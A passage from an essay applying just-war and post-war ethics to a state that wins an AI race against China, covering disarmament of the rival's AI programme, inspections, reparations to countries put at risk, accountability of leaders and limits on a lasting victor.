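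Loss of control over AI systems is a separate danger, which an American victory might not end and could make worse. American systems pose this danger as much as Chinese ones do, so it gives the winner no special authority. Any limit the winner justifies by citing this danger must also apply to the winner.

Somebody other than the winner should decide whether the danger has passed. There is a modest precedent from 1860, when France sent troops to Ottoman Syria after massacres of Christians. The other powers distrusted the French, so Napoleon III had to declare that his forces would seek no territory, exclusive influence or special terms of trade. The troops also had to leave by the end of February 1861. When the French wanted to stay longer, they had to convene an international conference, which gave them three more months, and then they left. But the other European powers were strong enough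 for France to care what they thought.

### What the winner might do

Disarming a rival's AI programme is more clearly connected to the original danger than anything else a winner might want to do. Bass would let the victor in a just war insist on some demilitarisation and arms control. After 1991 Iraq had to give up its most dangerous weapons and admit inspectors, but Iraq had invaded its neighbour. A winner that had not been attacked could at most demand that its rival close projects capable of producing a decisive advantage or escaping human control. The demand should lapse after a fixed term, say two years, unless a body that included the rival and some uninvolved countries renewed it. It should not cover medical or industrial AI. It should not cover nuclear weapons either, because a rival without them could not object effectively to whatever the winner did next.

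Regime change would need a different justification. Orend permits it only after a just war, against an illegitimate regime, with a minimally just government as the goal and respect for human rights throughout. A state that has fought no war fails the first condition. An advocate might appeal instead to Bass's exception for genocide, since the American government declared in January 2021 that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs. Other governments and many lawyers disagree about whether "genocide" is the right word, though not necessarily about the cruelty. If the charge is true, it could justify intervention to stop the killing or persecution regardless of who had won the AI race, and winning would only make that intervention easier.

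An intervention of this kind should include a wide range of governments, not only the winner's allies. Bass praises the presence of Russian troops in the NATO-led force in Bosnia because it showed that the force had not come to conquer. The intervention should last only until the new government can order its creators to leave, which Walzer says a legitimate government must be able to do. AI makes that test harder to apply. If the winner's models write much of what people read, voters' gratitude may show only that the models are persuasive. The winner would have to keep its models out of the country's politics before anyone could take a vote as consent.

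Permanent surveillance is the hardest case for the idea that the licence expires, because the knowledge of how to build dangerous AI will not go away. Inspectors might have to watch large data centres and chip factories for as long as a secret project could threaten everyone. But that is a reason for a standing international inspectorate that also visits the winner's sites, much as a treaty on nuclear materials can continue for decades without one country running it. The winner might inspect alone for a few months while others set up such a body, but it would have no comparable reason to read the messages of a billion people, most of whom could not build a superintelligence.

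Countries that carry out inspections also have a duty to the people who help them. Walzer argues that an occupier must give refuge to those who cooperated with it and are no longer safe, as France owed refuge to the Harkis, Algerians who had fought in its army. An engineer in Shanghai who reported a secret project would have the same claim to refuge from the inspecting countries.

Taking the loser's resources has almost nothing to do with the emergency. The winner might impound chips from a forbidden project, but it should either pay for them, at a price set by an independent court, or return them when the danger ends. Bass condemned George W. Bush's plan to keep contracts for rebuilding Iraq from countries that had not joined the war, because it made a supposedly just war look like a way to make money. A winner could also enrich itself without taking anything from the loser, by claiming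 minerals in space before anyone else could get there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but a state far ahead of everyone might use so much of what is there that the ban no longer mattered.

That leaves permanently blocking other countries' development, which no emergency can justify because the block would continue after the emergency ended. The closest historical parallel is the Morgenthau Plan, a 1944 American proposal to break up Germany and make it a mainly agricultural country. Bass thinks the plan would have been wrong even against the Nazis' successors. The Allies rejected it in that form, but in 1946 they held German steel production well below its pre-war level.

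France still had good reason to fear German coal and steel, so in 1951 it agreed with West Germany and four other countries to put these industries under a common authority. This was a better answer than control imposed on Germany by the victors, and it could last because it bound all six countries. A winner that believed no country should ever build a certain kind of AI could propose a similar authority, which other countries would help run and which would hold the winner to the same ban.

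### Repair and accountability

Most countries would have had no part in the race. In the earlier example, where racing added one percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone, about 65 million of the 80 million expected deaths would be outside the United States and China. Valuing each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards rich countries apply to their own citizens, puts the expected loss in those other countries at $65 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output.

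The winner can still owe something to the countries it put at risk, even if the catastrophe did not happen and the winner says it harmed nobody. We don't usually make a drunk driver who gets home safely compensate the pedestrians he passed, but we do punish him and take steps to stop him from doing it again. If the winner had kept its safety tests secret during the race, the countries put at risk would be entitled at least to a full account afterwards.

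I would base the case for repair on the security and bargaining power these countries would have lost, as well as on the risk. Bass argues that a state which starts a war in a good cause takes on more of the burden of rebuilding than one that fights in self-defence. A state that chose to race seems closer to the first. It could compensate these countries with medicines, protection against AI-designed diseases, and computers that poorer countries own outright. Access that the winner could cut off would be a poor form of repair, because it would make those countries more dependent. The winner could fairly deduct the benefits that the race brought them from what it owes, but not cures that slower development would also have brought.

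On Walzer's view of dirty hands, the leaders who gave the orders would have to answer for them too, even if they were right to give them. Victors have rarely held their own leaders to account in this way. The tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo tried no Allied leader for bombing cities. A British inquiry into the invasion of Iraq found in 2016 that the government had joined the war before exhausting peaceful options, but the inquiry had no power to punish anyone, and the prime minister responsible had left office nine years earlier.

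An inquiry into an AI race would need the forecasts that officials relied on, the warnings they overruled and the tests they skipped, so an independent archive should receive copies as the decisions are made. Prosecution is riskier than an inquiry. Bass warns that insisting on trials can make guilty leaders fight to the end, and he thinks peace must come before justice when the two conflict. A president who expected to go to prison would have a strong reason to keep control of a superintelligence. An amnesty might be worth the injustice if it persuaded him to leave office and testify. Bass also points out that justice can sometimes wait, as it did with the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, who went to The Hague only after losing power, but waiting would not work with a leader who might never lose power.

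### A victor that does not decline

Past victors did not stay so far ahead. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and within a generation West Germany and Japan were competing with American industry. Occupations are also expensive, and the soldiers want to leave. In January 1946 thousands of American troops demonstrated in Manila because the army was sending them home too slowly. Theorists of *jus post bellum* could therefore focus on how a victor behaved in the first decade or so after a war. Orend thinks successful reconstruction takes 8 to 12 years.

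A state with a decisive lead in AI might not decline. It could do its surveillance and enforcement cheaply with machines instead of soldiers who get homesick, and its lead might keep growing. Orend says a victor's serious violation of a settlement may give the wronged party a just cause to fight again, but this remedy would be useless to a country that would certainly lose.

The rule against irreversible reforms therefore matters more than it did in 1945. A winner should not, for example, put AI systems with fixed aims in charge of other countries' institutions, or divide up the resources of space while everyone else is too weak to bargain. The same restraint would protect the winner's own citizens, who might later elect a government that wants to undo what the winner did.

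An advocate of keeping the lead can use this rule to argue the opposite. If the winner holds on to its power, it can always give it up later, but if it lets others catch up and one of them proves to be a tyrant, it cannot undo that decision. This is a good argument for sharing power carefully and in stages. But only the winner has the option to reconsider. Brazil, for example, could not reopen the question in ten years, and the winner's officials would probably keep finding reasons to wait, as the Athenians did with their empire. Each control should therefore end on a fixed date unless countries outside the winner's alliance agree to extend it, and the winner should start transferring its powers while those countries can still put pressure on it if it stops.
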